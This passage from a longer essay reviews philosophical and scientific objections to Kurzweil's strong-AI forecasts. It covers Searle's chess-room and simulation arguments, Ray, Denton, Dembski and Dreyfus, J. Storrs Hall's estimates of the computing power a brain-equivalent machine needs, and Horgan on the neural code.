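Four of these critics contributed to *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong AI*: the philosopher John Searle, the zoologist Thomas Ray, the biochemist Michael Denton and the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski. Strong AI is the view that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. The book's editor was Jay Richards, a philosopher at the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, the belief that living things show the work of a designer. Kurzweil replied to each critic in the book,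 and in July 2002 he answered more questions in ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion with Richards and Dembski.

Some of the critics' objections are about what a machine could do, and others are about whether it would experience anything. The Turing test, on which Kurzweil based his forecast for 2029, measures only what the machine does.

### Searle's Chess Room

Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He assumed for the sake of argument that computers would become as powerful as Kurzweil predicted and do everything he said they would. Searle then argued that none of this would show that a computer understands anything or is conscious.

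Searle's main argument was nearly twenty years old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he proposed in 1980 to test any theory of how understanding arises by imagining oneself doing what the theory describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes an English speaker who knows no Chinese, sitting in a locked room with two batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside send in a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to send back, and they take what he sends as answers to their questions. Even if his answers are as good as a native speaker's, he does not understand a word of Chinese.

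For the review, Searle changed the subject to chess because Kurzweil had written about Deep Blue. A man who has never learned chess receives symbols that stand for positions on a board, though he does not know this. He looks them up in a rule book and sends back other symbols, and if the book is good enough he wins. Searle described Deep Blue in the same terms. It gave each position a score based on about 8,000 factors and picked the move that led to the highest score, and its symbols could just as well have stood for dance steps. Put in order, the argument is:

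1. A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their form alone.
2. The man in the room carries out the program and does not understand chess.
3. A computer running the program has nothing the man lacks that could give the symbols a meaning.
4. Therefore no computer understands chess just because it runs the program.

Kurzweil rejected the third premise in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in May 1999. He wrote, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," and argued that the man is likewise only a small part of a system, its central processing unit. In his view, any understanding would be spread across the whole program and the billions of notes the man would have to make while following it.

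Moravec (1999), in *Letter from Hans Moravec*, made the same point by estimating that the man would need about 50,000 years of work for each second of intelligent conversation. At one rule a second, that is about 1.6 trillion rules. The man would have no more idea of the conversation than a single neuron has, so his ignorance is poor evidence about the system as a whole.

Searle replied that the number of steps did not matter. He argued that the man does not understand because he cannot get from the symbols to their meanings, and that the whole computer cannot either. But this repeats the third premise, which the example of the man does not establish. Kurzweil and Moravec were right that a whole can have properties that none of its parts has, although they did not show that the whole system understands. *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009), a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*,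 argues that Searle's conclusion is too strong for his example to support. He needed to show that no possible program could produce understanding, and imagining one man in one room does not prove that.

In one of two further replies, Kurzweil said Searle had contradicted himself by describing a computer that answers convincingly in Chinese without understanding the language, because a competent questioner would soon expose such a machine. This does not answer Searle's point, because Searle had granted the convincing answers for the sake of argument and was asking what they prove.

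The better reply is in extracts posted by Angelica (2001), in *RE*, where Kurzweil applied Searle's reasoning to the brain. The concentration of a chemical at a synapse has no more meaning in itself than a symbol in a computer, so by the same reasoning a brain should not understand anything. Searle could answer that people know from their own case that brains understand, and that nobody knows this about programs. That is true, but it doesn't explain how brains understand. A program might copy understanding if it comes from the way neurons are organised, but might not if it comes from their chemistry.

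Searle and Kurzweil hardly disagreed about raw computing power. Searle wrote that more of it "moves us not one bit closer" to a conscious machine. Kurzweil protested that he had repeatedly called computational power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of intelligence, and that Searle had barely mentioned his main thesis, the reverse engineering of the brain. Searle answered that Kurzweil's book contained almost nothing about how the brain works or how it could produce consciousness.

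### The pizza and the artificial stomach

Searle also accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the thing it simulates. He argued that a computer model of a conscious brain is no more likely to be conscious than a perfect computer model of the stomach is to digest a pizza.

Kurzweil answered that his book was about a third category, a "functionally equivalent re-creation". He wrote that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza, and that engineers could likewise build something with the brain's power to produce its effects, as they already had with devices that replaced parts of the brain.

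Searle found the phrase "functionally equivalent" ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which function is meant. His example was his pocket calculator, which matches or beats him at producing answers to sums, but not at producing the conscious thoughts he has while working them out.

Kurzweil's example also helps Searle in one way. An artificial stomach digests by breaking down real food physically or chemically, so by Searle's definition it duplicates digestion. In his review, Searle had already said that he saw no objection in principle to an artificial brain that used "some chemistry different from neurons", provided that it had the brain's power to cause consciousness. He denied only that running a program could guarantee that power.

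Kurzweil still has the stronger argument about behaviour. Some activities, such as digestion, consist of changing a particular material, and a computer model of them changes nothing outside the computer. Others consist of producing the right information, and a good enough model of them actually performs them. A simulated calculator gives correct sums, and a simulated chess player can beat a real opponent. The brain's output to the rest of the body consists mostly of signals, which a computer connected to suitable machinery can also send. If a program sends the right ones in every situation, then as far as any observer can tell, it sees obstacles, plans journeys and holds conversations. Searle's argument gives no reason to expect such a program to fail at these tasks, and he did not claim that it would.

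His question about consciousness remains open because nobody knows whether consciousness depends on the information that a brain processes or on something its tissue does. Kurzweil did not claim to have a test for it. In the ISCID discussion, Richards argued that free choice is essential to real intelligence and that a machine governed by algorithms could hardly have it. Kurzweil replied that people would come to accept machines as conscious and responsible for their choices. He called this "a political and psychological prediction, not necessarily an ontological one", which left open whether people would be right.

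Kurzweil offered one argument that the machines would be conscious. He pointed out that surgeons already replace small parts of the nervous system with devices, and that nobody thinks a person with an implant is less than fully human. If surgeons went on replacing parts until none of the original brain remained, he argued, there would be no obvious point at which consciousness stopped. Searle objected that Kurzweil had changed his position, because an implant is hardware that acts on nerves, whereas Kurzweil's book had said that people would become "software, not hardware".

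The objection works against the implants of 1999. It is weaker if each replacement is a chip that runs a program and sends its neighbours the same signals the lost neuron would have sent. The patient would then behave normally throughout and keep saying that nothing had changed. To maintain his view, Searle has to accept that consciousness might fade during the process without the patient ever being able to report it, a possibility he had already accepted in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. This is strange but not contradictory, and the patient's reports could not settle the matter because they would be the same whether or not consciousness had faded.

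### Whether a brain computes at all

Searle thought all this rested on a deeper confusion between features of the world that exist whatever anyone thinks about them, such as mass, and features that exist only because people treat them in a certain way, such as money. He argued that computation is of the second kind. Inside an adding machine there are only changing voltages, which amount to 2 + 2 = 4 because people have agreed to read them that way. Likewise, a calculator is "intelligent" only because it is useful to people. Some processes in the brain can also be described as computation, but the description comes from an observer.

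If Searle is right, estimates of the brain's processing power depend on what someone decides to count as a calculation, so they do not measure anything that is simply there in the brain. That would help to explain why the estimates differ by a factor of a trillion. Kurzweil's letter did not answer this argument. His later comparison of a brain with a rock partly supports it, because he counted almost none of the rock's activity as useful computation.

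Still, a computer running a chess program differs from a rock regardless of anyone's opinion. If the opponent makes a different move, the machine's later states change to produce a suitable reply. Engineers can test this by changing the input. People choose the names for the states, but the pattern of causes and effects is a physical fact about the machine. Kurzweil wanted to copy this kind of pattern from the brain, so he does not need computation to be as real as mass.

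Moravec tried to turn Searle's distinction against him. Searle had said that a machine has thoughts only because observers attribute them to it. Moravec pointed out that observers also attribute to people the ability to attribute thoughts. A machine with that ability could attribute beliefs and feelings to itself, and would then have an inner life without an outside observer. This argument assumes what Searle disputed, because if the machine does not already have real thoughts, it only produces more symbols when it "attributes" beliefs to itself.

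### What Ray says the connections leave out

Searle allowed that a programmed machine might do everything a brain does. Thomas Ray, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma whose own research was on evolving computer programs, did not. Ray, in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, quoted a passage from the 1999 book about scanning someone's brain and copying it into a neural computer, "connection by connection, synapse by synapse, neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter". He argued that this could not work, because the brain is a chemical organ and much of its signalling does not pass through point-to-point connections. A wiring diagram would leave out several things:

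- Hormones reach the brain through the blood. The circulatory system therefore carries signals as well as keeping the brain alive.
- Nitric oxide, a gas, diffuses through the tissue between cells.
- Other chemical signals are less precise than a packet of neurotransmitter aimed at one synapse but more precise than a hormone.
- A neuron's membrane holds the cell together, and it is also the surface along which the electrical signal travels.
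- A brain needs a body, and its work depends on what the senses send it.

Kurzweil had written that much of a neuron's structure serves only to keep the cell alive, so a copy could omit it. Ray answered that nobody can separate the parts that handle information from the parts that support life. He added that brains and computers are made of materials with different physical, chemical and electrical properties, and that methods that suit one will not suit the other. He concluded that copying an organic brain into a computer is impossible, and he thought this also ruled out building an AI by reverse engineering the brain.

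The conclusion follows only for a copy built from physical silicon neurons. Ray took Kurzweil to be proposing such a copy, although he admitted that the passage did not say so. A silicon part shaped like a neuron would not behave like one, and Ray called the result a "dynamic sculpture" with no relation to a human brain. A program, however, can store the concentration of nitric oxide at each point in the tissue as a number and update that number as the gas spreads, even though there is no gas in the computer. It can include hormones in the same way. Carlsmith judged that hormones may add little to the computing power needed because they act slowly.

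Ray also set a very high standard when he wrote that a computer could never "precisely and exactly" copy the function of a brain. Even a person's own brain does not work in exactly the same way before and after a cup of coffee. A functional equivalent has to preserve whatever affects what the person can do, and nobody has shown that this includes every detail of the chemistry.

Ray's list is much more damaging to Kurzweil's hope of copying the brain without understanding it. Kurzweil had written that researchers could literally copy the brain without understanding all of it, but also that they would need to understand its main methods of processing information. Ray noticed the conflict. Researchers have to know what each part does before they can decide what a copy may omit. If they omit nothing, they have to measure every hormone, gas and membrane as well as the wiring. Detailed copying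 therefore makes up for less of the missing knowledge than Kurzweil suggested.

In the ISCID discussion, Kurzweil generally answered such objections by saying that nonbiological systems can emulate anything in a biological one. He had written in his Edge essay that computers could already emulate a neuron, or even a substantial cluster of neurons, "in great detail and accuracy". Emulating a cluster is a poor test of Ray's objection, because many of the signals on Ray's list act across whole regions or come from other organs. A model of a few cells could therefore be accurate without including those signals.

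Ray partly agreed with Kurzweil. He thought computers would probably reach the brain's processing power some day, and he wrote that no amount of power is intelligent "unless it is properly organized". He was much less sure that anyone could organise it. The largest programs of the time had tens of millions of lines of code, and complex machines such as space probes were failing at an alarming rate.

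He expected machine intelligence, if it appeared, to be unlike human intelligence. He asked readers to imagine robots who have never seen organic life and are handed a flask of water, methane and ammonia. The robots might think of building tiny molecular switches, but never of building neurons or a body to feed them. He thought people who look at computers and think of copying brains make a similar mistake. He proposed letting programs evolve freely on spare computers, in a kind of nature reserve, until they found methods of their own. He admitted that this approach had so far achieved little. The programs in such experiments had at most several thousand bits of genetic information, about a millionth of the 6 billion bits that Kurzweil gave for the human genome.

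### Denton on organisms and Dembski on the mind

In his chapter *Organism and Machine*, Denton argued that living things are organised differently from machines. An engineer makes the parts of a machine separately and then assembles them, and each part stays the same when removed. The parts of an organism form together and shape one another. He argued that human abilities depend on this kind of organisation, which machines lack, so there is no good reason to expect human abilities from machines.

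One of his examples was the protein, a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. Each link's position depends on forces from many others, so nobody can work out the shape one link at a time. Dembski cited this example in *The Primacy of the First Person* as a case of properties that cannot be "reduced in some neat modular way".

Kurzweil accepted most of Denton's description of organisms but denied that machines have to be different. He argued that engineers can use the same principles and already did in pattern recognition. Training a neural network adjusts all the connections together, and the effect of each one depends on the rest. He also said in the ISCID discussion that the compressed human genome is only about 24 million bytes, and about half of that describes the brain. That is far too little to specify 100 trillion connections. The genome sets up partly random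 wiring, which then organises itself through learning.

This answers Denton's argument as he stated it, because a machine built by people can still have parts that shape one another. Proteins also turned out to be a poor example of something beyond computers, since in 2020 AlphaFold, a neural network from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. Denton's description does raise a problem for the plan to model the brain region by region. If each region develops and works through constant exchange with the others, a model of one region may contain errors that appear only when researchers connect it to the other models.

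Dembski objected on different grounds, holding that the mind is not material at all. His chapter in the book abridged an article that first appeared in the religious magazine *First Things* in October 1999 (Mind Matters, 2021). In his 2002 reply to Kurzweil, he supposed for the sake of argument that every state of a brain could be matched with a state of a computer. He wrote that this would not show that the two have the same abilities, just as matching spoken words with written ones does not explain how people communicate. He compared the brain to a book, which informs nobody until someone reads it, and the mind to the reader.

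Matching states one by one proves very little, but Kurzweil assumed more than that. In a functional equivalent, each state must also lead to the next as it does in the brain, so that the same input produces the same output. If the brain needs a reader in order to think, as Dembski's comparison with a book implies, he also has to explain how the reader thinks. He said only that the first person is irreducible. When Kurzweil joked that he would like to know where to get some of this extra-material ingredient if it existed, Dembski answered that the "I" who wanted it was the ingredient.

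### Dreyfus on judgement, skill and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, attacked a belief that most of its researchers then held: that intelligent behaviour consists of applying rules to facts. He set out his case in *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and developed it with his brother Stuart in *Mind over Machine* in 1986. It has three premises and a conclusion:

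1. Skilled people mostly do not follow rules. Beginners do, but with experience they come to see directly what a situation calls for.
2. To see this, a person has to recognise what matters. Rules for picking out the relevant facts would need further rules saying when to apply them, and so on without end.
3. People escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and habits, and grew up among other people, so some things already matter to them.
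4. A program made of explicit facts and rules therefore cannot reproduce human judgement.

The brothers tested the first premise on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He played a slightly weaker player at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. The sums should have left him almost no time to analyse positions, yet he more than held his own. This fits the idea that he recognised good moves without reasoning them out, but it was an informal trial of one player and does not rule out fast unconscious calculation.

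Kurzweil agreed with Dreyfus about the limits of rules. In the ISCID discussion, someone asked him about the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a program to work out which of the things it knows are relevant. He said that expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules, would never achieve "the suppleness and subtlety of human intelligence". He gave the example of a child catching a ball, saying that she does not solve equations for its path, even unconsciously, and that she catches badly until she has practised.

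Kurzweil and Dreyfus drew different conclusions because Kurzweil wanted to copy whatever the child's brain does when she catches the ball. Dreyfus's first two premises do not apply to a neuron-level simulation, because its programmers write rules for how neurons behave and need not write any for catching balls or recognising what matters. Dreyfus accepted that a computer might in principle reproduce human behaviour by solving the equations for the brain's physics and chemistry. His doubt about that kind of machine concerned processing power, since he thought the calculation could be impossibly large.

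The third premise does apply to simulated neurons. In a 1988 essay on neural networks, the Dreyfus brothers argued that a network will generalise from its experience as humans do only if it shares people's sense of what is appropriate. That requires similar needs and emotions, and a body that can move and get hurt in similar ways, so by their argument a simulated brain with no body could not become skilled as people do.

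Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who bet against Kurzweil on the Turing test, also argued from the importance of the body. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) called Kapor's essay a concise statement of "the classic arguments" against machines of that level within a few decades. Kurzweil did not dispute that a human mind needs a body. He had written in 1999 that a mind without one would soon become depressed, and he expected machines to have bodies, physical or simulated.

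That answer shows that a machine could have human judgement, but it also means the software has to include more. A copy of an adult's brain would already contain that person's skills, though they would work only in a body similar enough to the old one. A new machine would have to acquire such skills by acting in the world and dealing with people.

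## 2006 to 2013: J. Storrs Hall on what is missing once the processing power exists

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who had written a book on nanotechnology, argued in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006) that AI lacked a program able to acquire skills for itself. Unlike the critics, he thought a machine could have human abilities, and he believed the hardware was nearly good enough already. The essay appeared in a nanotechnology journal, and Kurzweil's website reprinted it the next day.

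### A decision-maker worth a million dollars

Hall started from estimates of the brain's processing power. Kurzweil's was 10¹⁶ operations per second, or 10,000 teraops, where one teraop is a trillion operations per second. Others, such as Moravec's, were a hundred to a thousand times lower. Hall thought the estimates were consistent, because Moravec assumed efficient programs and Kurzweil, as Hall understood him, assumed a more detailed simulation of the brain. He therefore put human-equivalent processing power at 10 to 10,000 teraops.

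He then listed how much computing a buyer could get for two different sums, assuming a thousandfold improvement every decade:

| Year | Teraops for $1,000 | Teraops for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2010 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2020 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Hall argued that a true AI would be worth far more than the $1,000 in Kurzweil's forecast, since a good decision-maker would be worth at least a million dollars to a corporation. Paying a thousand times as much brings the date forward by ten years. By Hall's figures, a million dollars bought about 60 teraops in 2006, well inside his range. He concluded that there was already enough processing power for AI based on sophisticated algorithms, and wrote, "We only need to know how to program it."

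Grace (2015) used wages to arrive at the same price. Hardware that lasts three years and does the work of someone paid $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million. At that wage, $1 million pays for 20,000 of the 26,000 hours in three years, so the machine would have to work through most nights. Moravec expected human-level machines to arrive only once hardware was much cheaper. He thought nobody would waste a computer costing tens of millions of dollars on what any human can do when it could be solving urgent scientific problems. His objection is weaker for a $1 million machine that makes better decisions than the managers a company could hire.

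But Hall's prices were too optimistic. Moravec recorded that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that ran at just over 10 teraops and cost about six million dollars, a record low. That is less than 2 teraops per million dollars, whereas Hall's figures imply about 16. Reaching the bottom of his range in 2006 would probably have cost a few million dollars, which many corporations could afford. At the Virginia Tech price, the top of the range would have cost about six billion. The power was therefore available only to someone who could write programs as efficient as Moravec assumed, and nobody could yet do that for most of what the brain does.

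### Rating brains and machines by their exponents

In *Beyond AI* (2007), Hall introduced a simpler scale that rates a machine by the exponent of 10 in its operations per second, so each extra point means ten times the processing power. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, rates 3.7, and a top-end PC of 2007 rates about 11. Deep Blue rates 12.5, but only for chess. IBM's $30 million Blue Gene supercomputer rates a little over 14. Hall reprinted the passage in 2009 in *HEPP*, a post on the website of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology.

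Hall rated the brain by multiplying its parts, which on this scale means adding exponents:

- Up to 100 billion neurons: 11
- Up to 10,000 connections for each neuron: 4
- Up to 100 firings per second: 2

The total is 17. Hall lowered it to 16 because all three inputs are maximums and the brain, like other organs, does not always work at full capacity. The size of this reduction was a guess. With Carlsmith's lower firing rates, the same sum gives 14 to 15.

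Hall also rated a person doing arithmetic with pencil and paper at about minus two, or one operation every hundred seconds, which is eighteen points below the rating of the person's own brain.

Hall assumed that computers gain 2.5 points per decade at the same price. A 2007 PC, at 11 points, would therefore take two decades to reach the brain's 16, so a cheap computer would match the brain in about 2027. His essay from the year before used a faster rate, a thousandfold gain or three points per decade, which would move the date to about 2024. If the trend continues, a brain ten times as powerful as estimated would delay the date by only four years.

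### How much a good program can save

Hall used the term "human equivalent processing power" (HEPP) for the processing power that a given author thinks human-level AI needs. He named three levels after their supporters. The dates in the last column come from applying his rate of 2.5 points per decade to the PC of 2007.

| Level | Rating | What it assumes about the software | Date for a cheap computer |
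|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil HEPP | 16 | Programmers copy the brain's circuits at a fairly low level | 2027 |
| Moravec HEPP | 13.5 | Efficient algorithms replace much of what the brain does the hard way | 2017 |
| Minsky HEPP | 11 | The right program would run on an existing PC | 2007 |

The differences between the ratings measure how much computing good algorithms can save. Moravec's level requires about 300 times less computing than Kurzweil's, and Minsky's requires 100,000 times less. If Minsky was right, matching the brain's processing power is not necessary, and the first part of Kurzweil's claim is false.

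Hall got 13.5 by averaging the 13 and 14 in Moravec's two books, again on the grounds that the brain does not run at full capacity. But Moravec had replaced the 13 because he had changed how he scaled up from the retina, so there was little reason to average the two figures. The half point makes a difference of only two years.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory in 1959, kept insisting that existing computers were adequate, as McCarthy had in the 1970s. Hall gave Minsky a rating of 11 "to keep things simple", because that was the power of a good PC at the time. The rating wasn't based on any measurement of the brain, and Hall would have had to choose a lower one if he had written the book ten years earlier.

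In an interview with Discover about his book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky described what he thought was missing. He said people can deal with so many situations because they have several ways of thinking about anything, such as words, logic and pictures, and they switch when one fails. He wanted to build a machine that could do the same and that had knowledge about thinking itself, so it would get better at solving problems. He thought he could build it in three to five years with five good programmers. He also wrote, in Edge's *Smart Machines*, that computers were now powerful enough to simulate theories of the mind too complex for psychologists to test by experiment.

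Three to five years looks far too short given Minsky's own account of common sense. He guessed that a person draws on perhaps 50 million small pieces of everyday knowledge and has "some unknown system" for finding the five or ten that are relevant to a problem. Douglas Lenat, who had led the CYC project since 1984, had collected a couple of million such pieces in roughly twenty years. At that pace, 50 million would take about five centuries. Minsky thought people find the relevant pieces by analogy, but he knew of only three or four researchers working on that kind of reasoning. He had good reasons for thinking that AI lacked more than computing power, but they do not show that a 2007 PC had enough, because nobody can work out how much power an unknown method needs.

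### What Kurzweil's figure was for

Hall wrote that Kurzweil made his estimate assuming that neuron-level simulation would be needed. This misreads *The Singularity Is Near*, in which Kurzweil gave separate figures for two purposes.

His figure for human-level intelligence was for functional equivalents of the brain's regions, and he based it on three examples:

1. Moravec's estimate for the retina, scaled up to the whole brain, gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second.
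2. Watts's software needs 10¹¹ to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain needs about 10¹⁴.
3. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, needed 10⁸. At the same rate per neuron, the whole brain needs about 10¹⁵.

Kurzweil then adopted 10¹⁶ to be on the safe side.

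Kurzweil gave the higher figure of 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's memories, skills and personality, which he thought might require a model of individual neurons and their parts. He started with 10¹⁴ connections, each able to signal once every five milliseconds, or about 10¹⁶ signals per second. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to cover the complicated interactions inside a neuron. In the book's epilogue, he put the limit of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Kurzweil (2007), in *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine*, again called 10¹⁶ sufficient for functional emulation and said he did not think it was necessary to simulate every neuron.

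Hall's mistake is easy to understand, because Kurzweil had reached nearly the same number in 1999 by counting signals through connections, and the 2005 calculation for copying a person has 10¹⁶ as an intermediate result before it reaches 10¹⁹.

With this correction, a neuron-level copy as Kurzweil described it rates 19 on the HEPP scale, and at Hall's rate of improvement a cheap computer would reach that level in about 2039. Kurzweil's three examples of functional simulation rate 14 to 15, close to Moravec's 14, and one of them is Moravec's own. Most of the gap Hall saw between Kurzweil and Moravec came from Kurzweil's safety margin, and the two largely agreed about how much computing good programs could save. Hall's 16 still works as his own estimate for a very simple simulation in which each signal takes one operation.

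### Programs written for slow machines

Hall accepted Moravec's account of why AI had stalled in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers' computers hardly became faster. He added that the shortage of processing power had influenced which programs they wrote. Their computers carried out one instruction after another, so researchers favoured algorithms that ran quickly on such serial machines. Demand for practical applications in the 1980s strengthened this preference.

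Hall thought this led researchers to waste a huge amount of effort on "premature optimization", a programmers' term for making a program faster before it does the right job. He argued that they should first find algorithms for general intelligence that work, and only then make them efficient.

This weakens McCarthy's old test, in which a slow computer with the right program should still give the right answer, only later. Researchers who reject a method because it runs too slowly may never develop it far enough to find out whether it works. A field that has lacked computing power for decades can therefore still lack the right software when the power arrives, and may need years to revisit ideas it gave up.

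Hall's advice that researchers leave efficiency until last also fits poorly with his best guess at the power needed, a Moravec HEPP, because that level assumes very efficient programs. The first program to work might be inefficient and need a much more powerful machine, even if later versions ran on a smaller one.

Affordable machines of that power arrived earlier than Hall expected. In 2007 he had predicted that $1,000 would buy a Moravec-level machine around 2020. In his 2009 post for the Foresight Institute, he admitted that he had not accounted for graphics processors. These chips draw images by doing many simple calculations at once, and programmers had begun to use them for other work. About $500 now bought a couple of teraflops (trillion floating-point operations per second), so sixteen processors costing $8,000 in total would provide a Moravec HEPP. Hall considered that within a hobbyist's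 reach and said that, as far as raw speed was concerned, he would be happy to try to build an AI on such a machine.

Graphics processors reach these speeds only if a program can split its work into many parts that run at once. They therefore worked best with a different kind of program from the serial ones researchers had spent decades making faster. The neural networks that succeeded after 2012 suited them well.

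### A program that learns and extends itself

In his 2006 essay, Hall wrote that existing techniques could produce an expert program for any well-defined field. He thought the breakthrough still to come was "a program that learns and extends itself" and that everything else was essentially in place. His best example of a system that creates and modifies itself was a child.

In *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, an essay for members of the institute, Hall explained the distinction with chess. People call a good player intelligent because the player learned the game by watching, imitating and gradually building skill. A chess computer has the skill because programmers worked it out and built it in. Hall held that intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, so a machine that merely has them is not necessarily intelligent.

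Hall's other example was a satellite navigation unit. It plans routes about as well as a good human navigator and understands some spoken commands, which would have amazed AI researchers in the 1960s. But owning one does not help anyone build the next AI device. Hall called the missing property autogeny, a technology's capacity to help produce more technology of its own kind. He expected AI to acquire it within the next decade.

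Hall wanted a program whose learning increased the range of things it could learn next, so he was unimpressed by programs that were very good at one task. Kurzweil's speech recognisers already learned in 2006, in the sense that they improved with more recordings, but no amount of speech would have taught one to play chess. Hall's specification was incomplete, because it covered what the program must achieve but not how, and he could not say how close anyone was to writing such a program.

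He set a lower target in another post, the Foresight Institute's *AI: how close are we?* There he divided intelligence into three parts:

- Skills, from pouring coffee to solving problems in calculus.
- Meta-skills, such as recognising which skill a situation calls for and making plans that combine several.
- The ability to learn new skills and meta-skills, by imitation or by inventing them.

Hall argued that a machine that learned only from teaching and imitation, and never did anything original, would still be useful. Its ability to learn would be limited, but he remarked that the same is true of quite a few people. He thought the methods in the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, were enough to build the equivalent of "a dull but functional human", which would run on about one rack of servers filled with graphics processors.

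In this case, the missing piece was a large, coordinated project to combine all the known skills and techniques in a single system. Hall described AI as "a cottage industry" and thought that such a project would cost more than one extra dull human was worth, though cheaper hardware and better software might change that by 2020. His calculation leaves out an advantage that Kurzweil had emphasised, that anyone can copy a finished program. The project's owners would pay to develop the system only once and could then run as many copies as their servers could support.

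Nobody carried out the project, so Hall's claim that the techniques were sufficient remained untested. There are two reasons to doubt it. His list of meta-skills includes recognising what a situation calls for, which Dreyfus had argued no set of rules could capture. Hall also noticed that the textbook was weakest on how a program could work out its own formal description of the world from unstructured data. Without that ability, programmers would have to write the descriptions by hand for every skill, as Lenat's team was doing for common sense. Trained networks, which learn directly from unstructured data, later made the most progress with it.

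### Software without a copied brain

Hall and Kurzweil both denied that processing power would be enough, but they expected to get the software in different ways. Kurzweil expected researchers to find the brain's methods first, and the finished machine to then learn as a child does. Hall thought the missing software was the ability to learn, and that it did not matter whether this came from the brain. He called Kurzweil's estimates "the conservative baseline, with every advance made the hard way". He thought the sudden insight that AI needed might come from neuroscience or from research on machine learning. Minsky went further and told Discover that he did not regard neuroscience as serious.

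In his 2007 article, Kurzweil too expected other AI research to help. He wrote that a machine would pass the Turing test through general AI and reverse engineering "working together". But a delay in neuroscience would undermine his date and hardly change Hall's expectations.

The disadvantage of Hall's approach is that it provides no schedule, because researchers cannot measure how close they are to a breakthrough the way they can count the brain regions they have modelled. Hall admitted that breakthroughs are hard to predict but argued that not predicting them is just as much a mistake. His example was powered flight, which by his account most scientists still considered impossible for about four years after the Wright brothers had flown. The example shows that experts can overlook something that has already happened, but it does not help estimate when somebody will write a program that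 nobody yet knows how to write.

Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, returned to the question of timing by re-examining a 1985 forecast by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning. Hall credited Solomonoff with arguably the first formal mathematical model of the Singularity. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected a general theory of problem solving in AI between 1986 and 2035, followed five to ten years later by programs that could improve themselves and understand English. He was far more precise about hardware because he could project the price of computers from a trend. He predicted that a machine for a still more advanced stage would cost about $100,000 by 2005. Hall compared Solomonoff's milestones and model with a further 25 years of experience and proposed a revised version.

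A long wait for the software would also make its arrival more abrupt. By the figures in Hall's 2006 essay, a million dollars would buy a million teraops in 2020, a hundred times the top of his range for a human-equivalent machine. If somebody found the right program only then, its first users could run it far faster than human speed or run many copies at once. Hall thought runaway AI might well be the first major danger from new technology to arrive, because it did not depend on factories that build things atom by atom.

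## 2008 to 2016: Objections from how the brain perceives, remembers and develops

Hall's approach did not require a copy of the brain, but Kurzweil still expected to take most of the software from the brain. From about 2008 a new group of critics, including several scientists who study brains or living cells, asked whether anyone knew enough to do that. Most of them set aside the older dispute over whether a simulated brain would understand anything and argued that nobody knew what a simulation would have to include.

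### Counting spikes without knowing the code

The science journalist John Horgan criticised Kurzweil's forecasts in 2008 and returned to the subject about two years later in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* He was answering the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who had written that reverse engineering the brain was "becoming increasingly plausible". Horgan repeated the usual estimate that the brain performs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) or more operations per second, based on 100 billion cells, each with as many as 100,000 synapses, and one spike a second at each synapse. He wrote that computers were fast approaching that speed, but that this meant little because scientists did not know how the brain encodes information.

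The neural code is the set of rules by which neural activity represents what an animal perceives, remembers or intends. One spike from a neuron looks much like the next, so the information must lie in how many spikes there are, when they come, or which other neurons fire with them. Researchers have found examples of all three. A touch receptor in the skin fires faster under heavier pressure. A barn owl locates a mouse in the dark partly by comparing when a sound reaches each ear, and its neurons respond to differences of less than a ten-thousandth of a second. In the part of the cortex that controls movement, the combined firing of a few hundred neurons predicts fairly well where the arm will go, though any one neuron predicts it poorly.

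Suppose a neuron fires ten times in one second. Someone counting operations would get ten whether or not the timing of the spikes matters, but the timing affects how much information they can carry. If only the number of spikes matters, and it can be anything from 0 to 100, the neuron can convey at most about 7 bits in that second. If the timing matters to the millisecond, ten spikes can be arranged among the thousand time slots in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, which is enough to convey about 78 bits.

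Horgan added that a computer uses one fixed machine code, whereas a brain may use many codes that change with experience. The brain may also process information at levels above and below the neuron. Researchers therefore could not tell "what to include in a simulation and what to leave out".

This objection is weaker against a neuron-level simulation than against a functional equivalent. A simulation that reproduced every relevant signal would also reproduce the code, even if the programmer could not read it. But the programmer would still have to know whether to preserve spike times, chemical levels or both. To write a functional equivalent of a region, the programmer would also need to know what its inputs and outputs represent, as Watts did for the early stages of hearing.

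Horgan exaggerated when he wrote that scientists had "no idea" how the brain encodes information. Cochlear implants work because engineers know enough of the code in the auditory nerve to send signals in it. But researchers know far more about neurons close to the senses or the muscles than about how the cortex represents a plan or the meaning of a remark.

### Whether the brain stores memories

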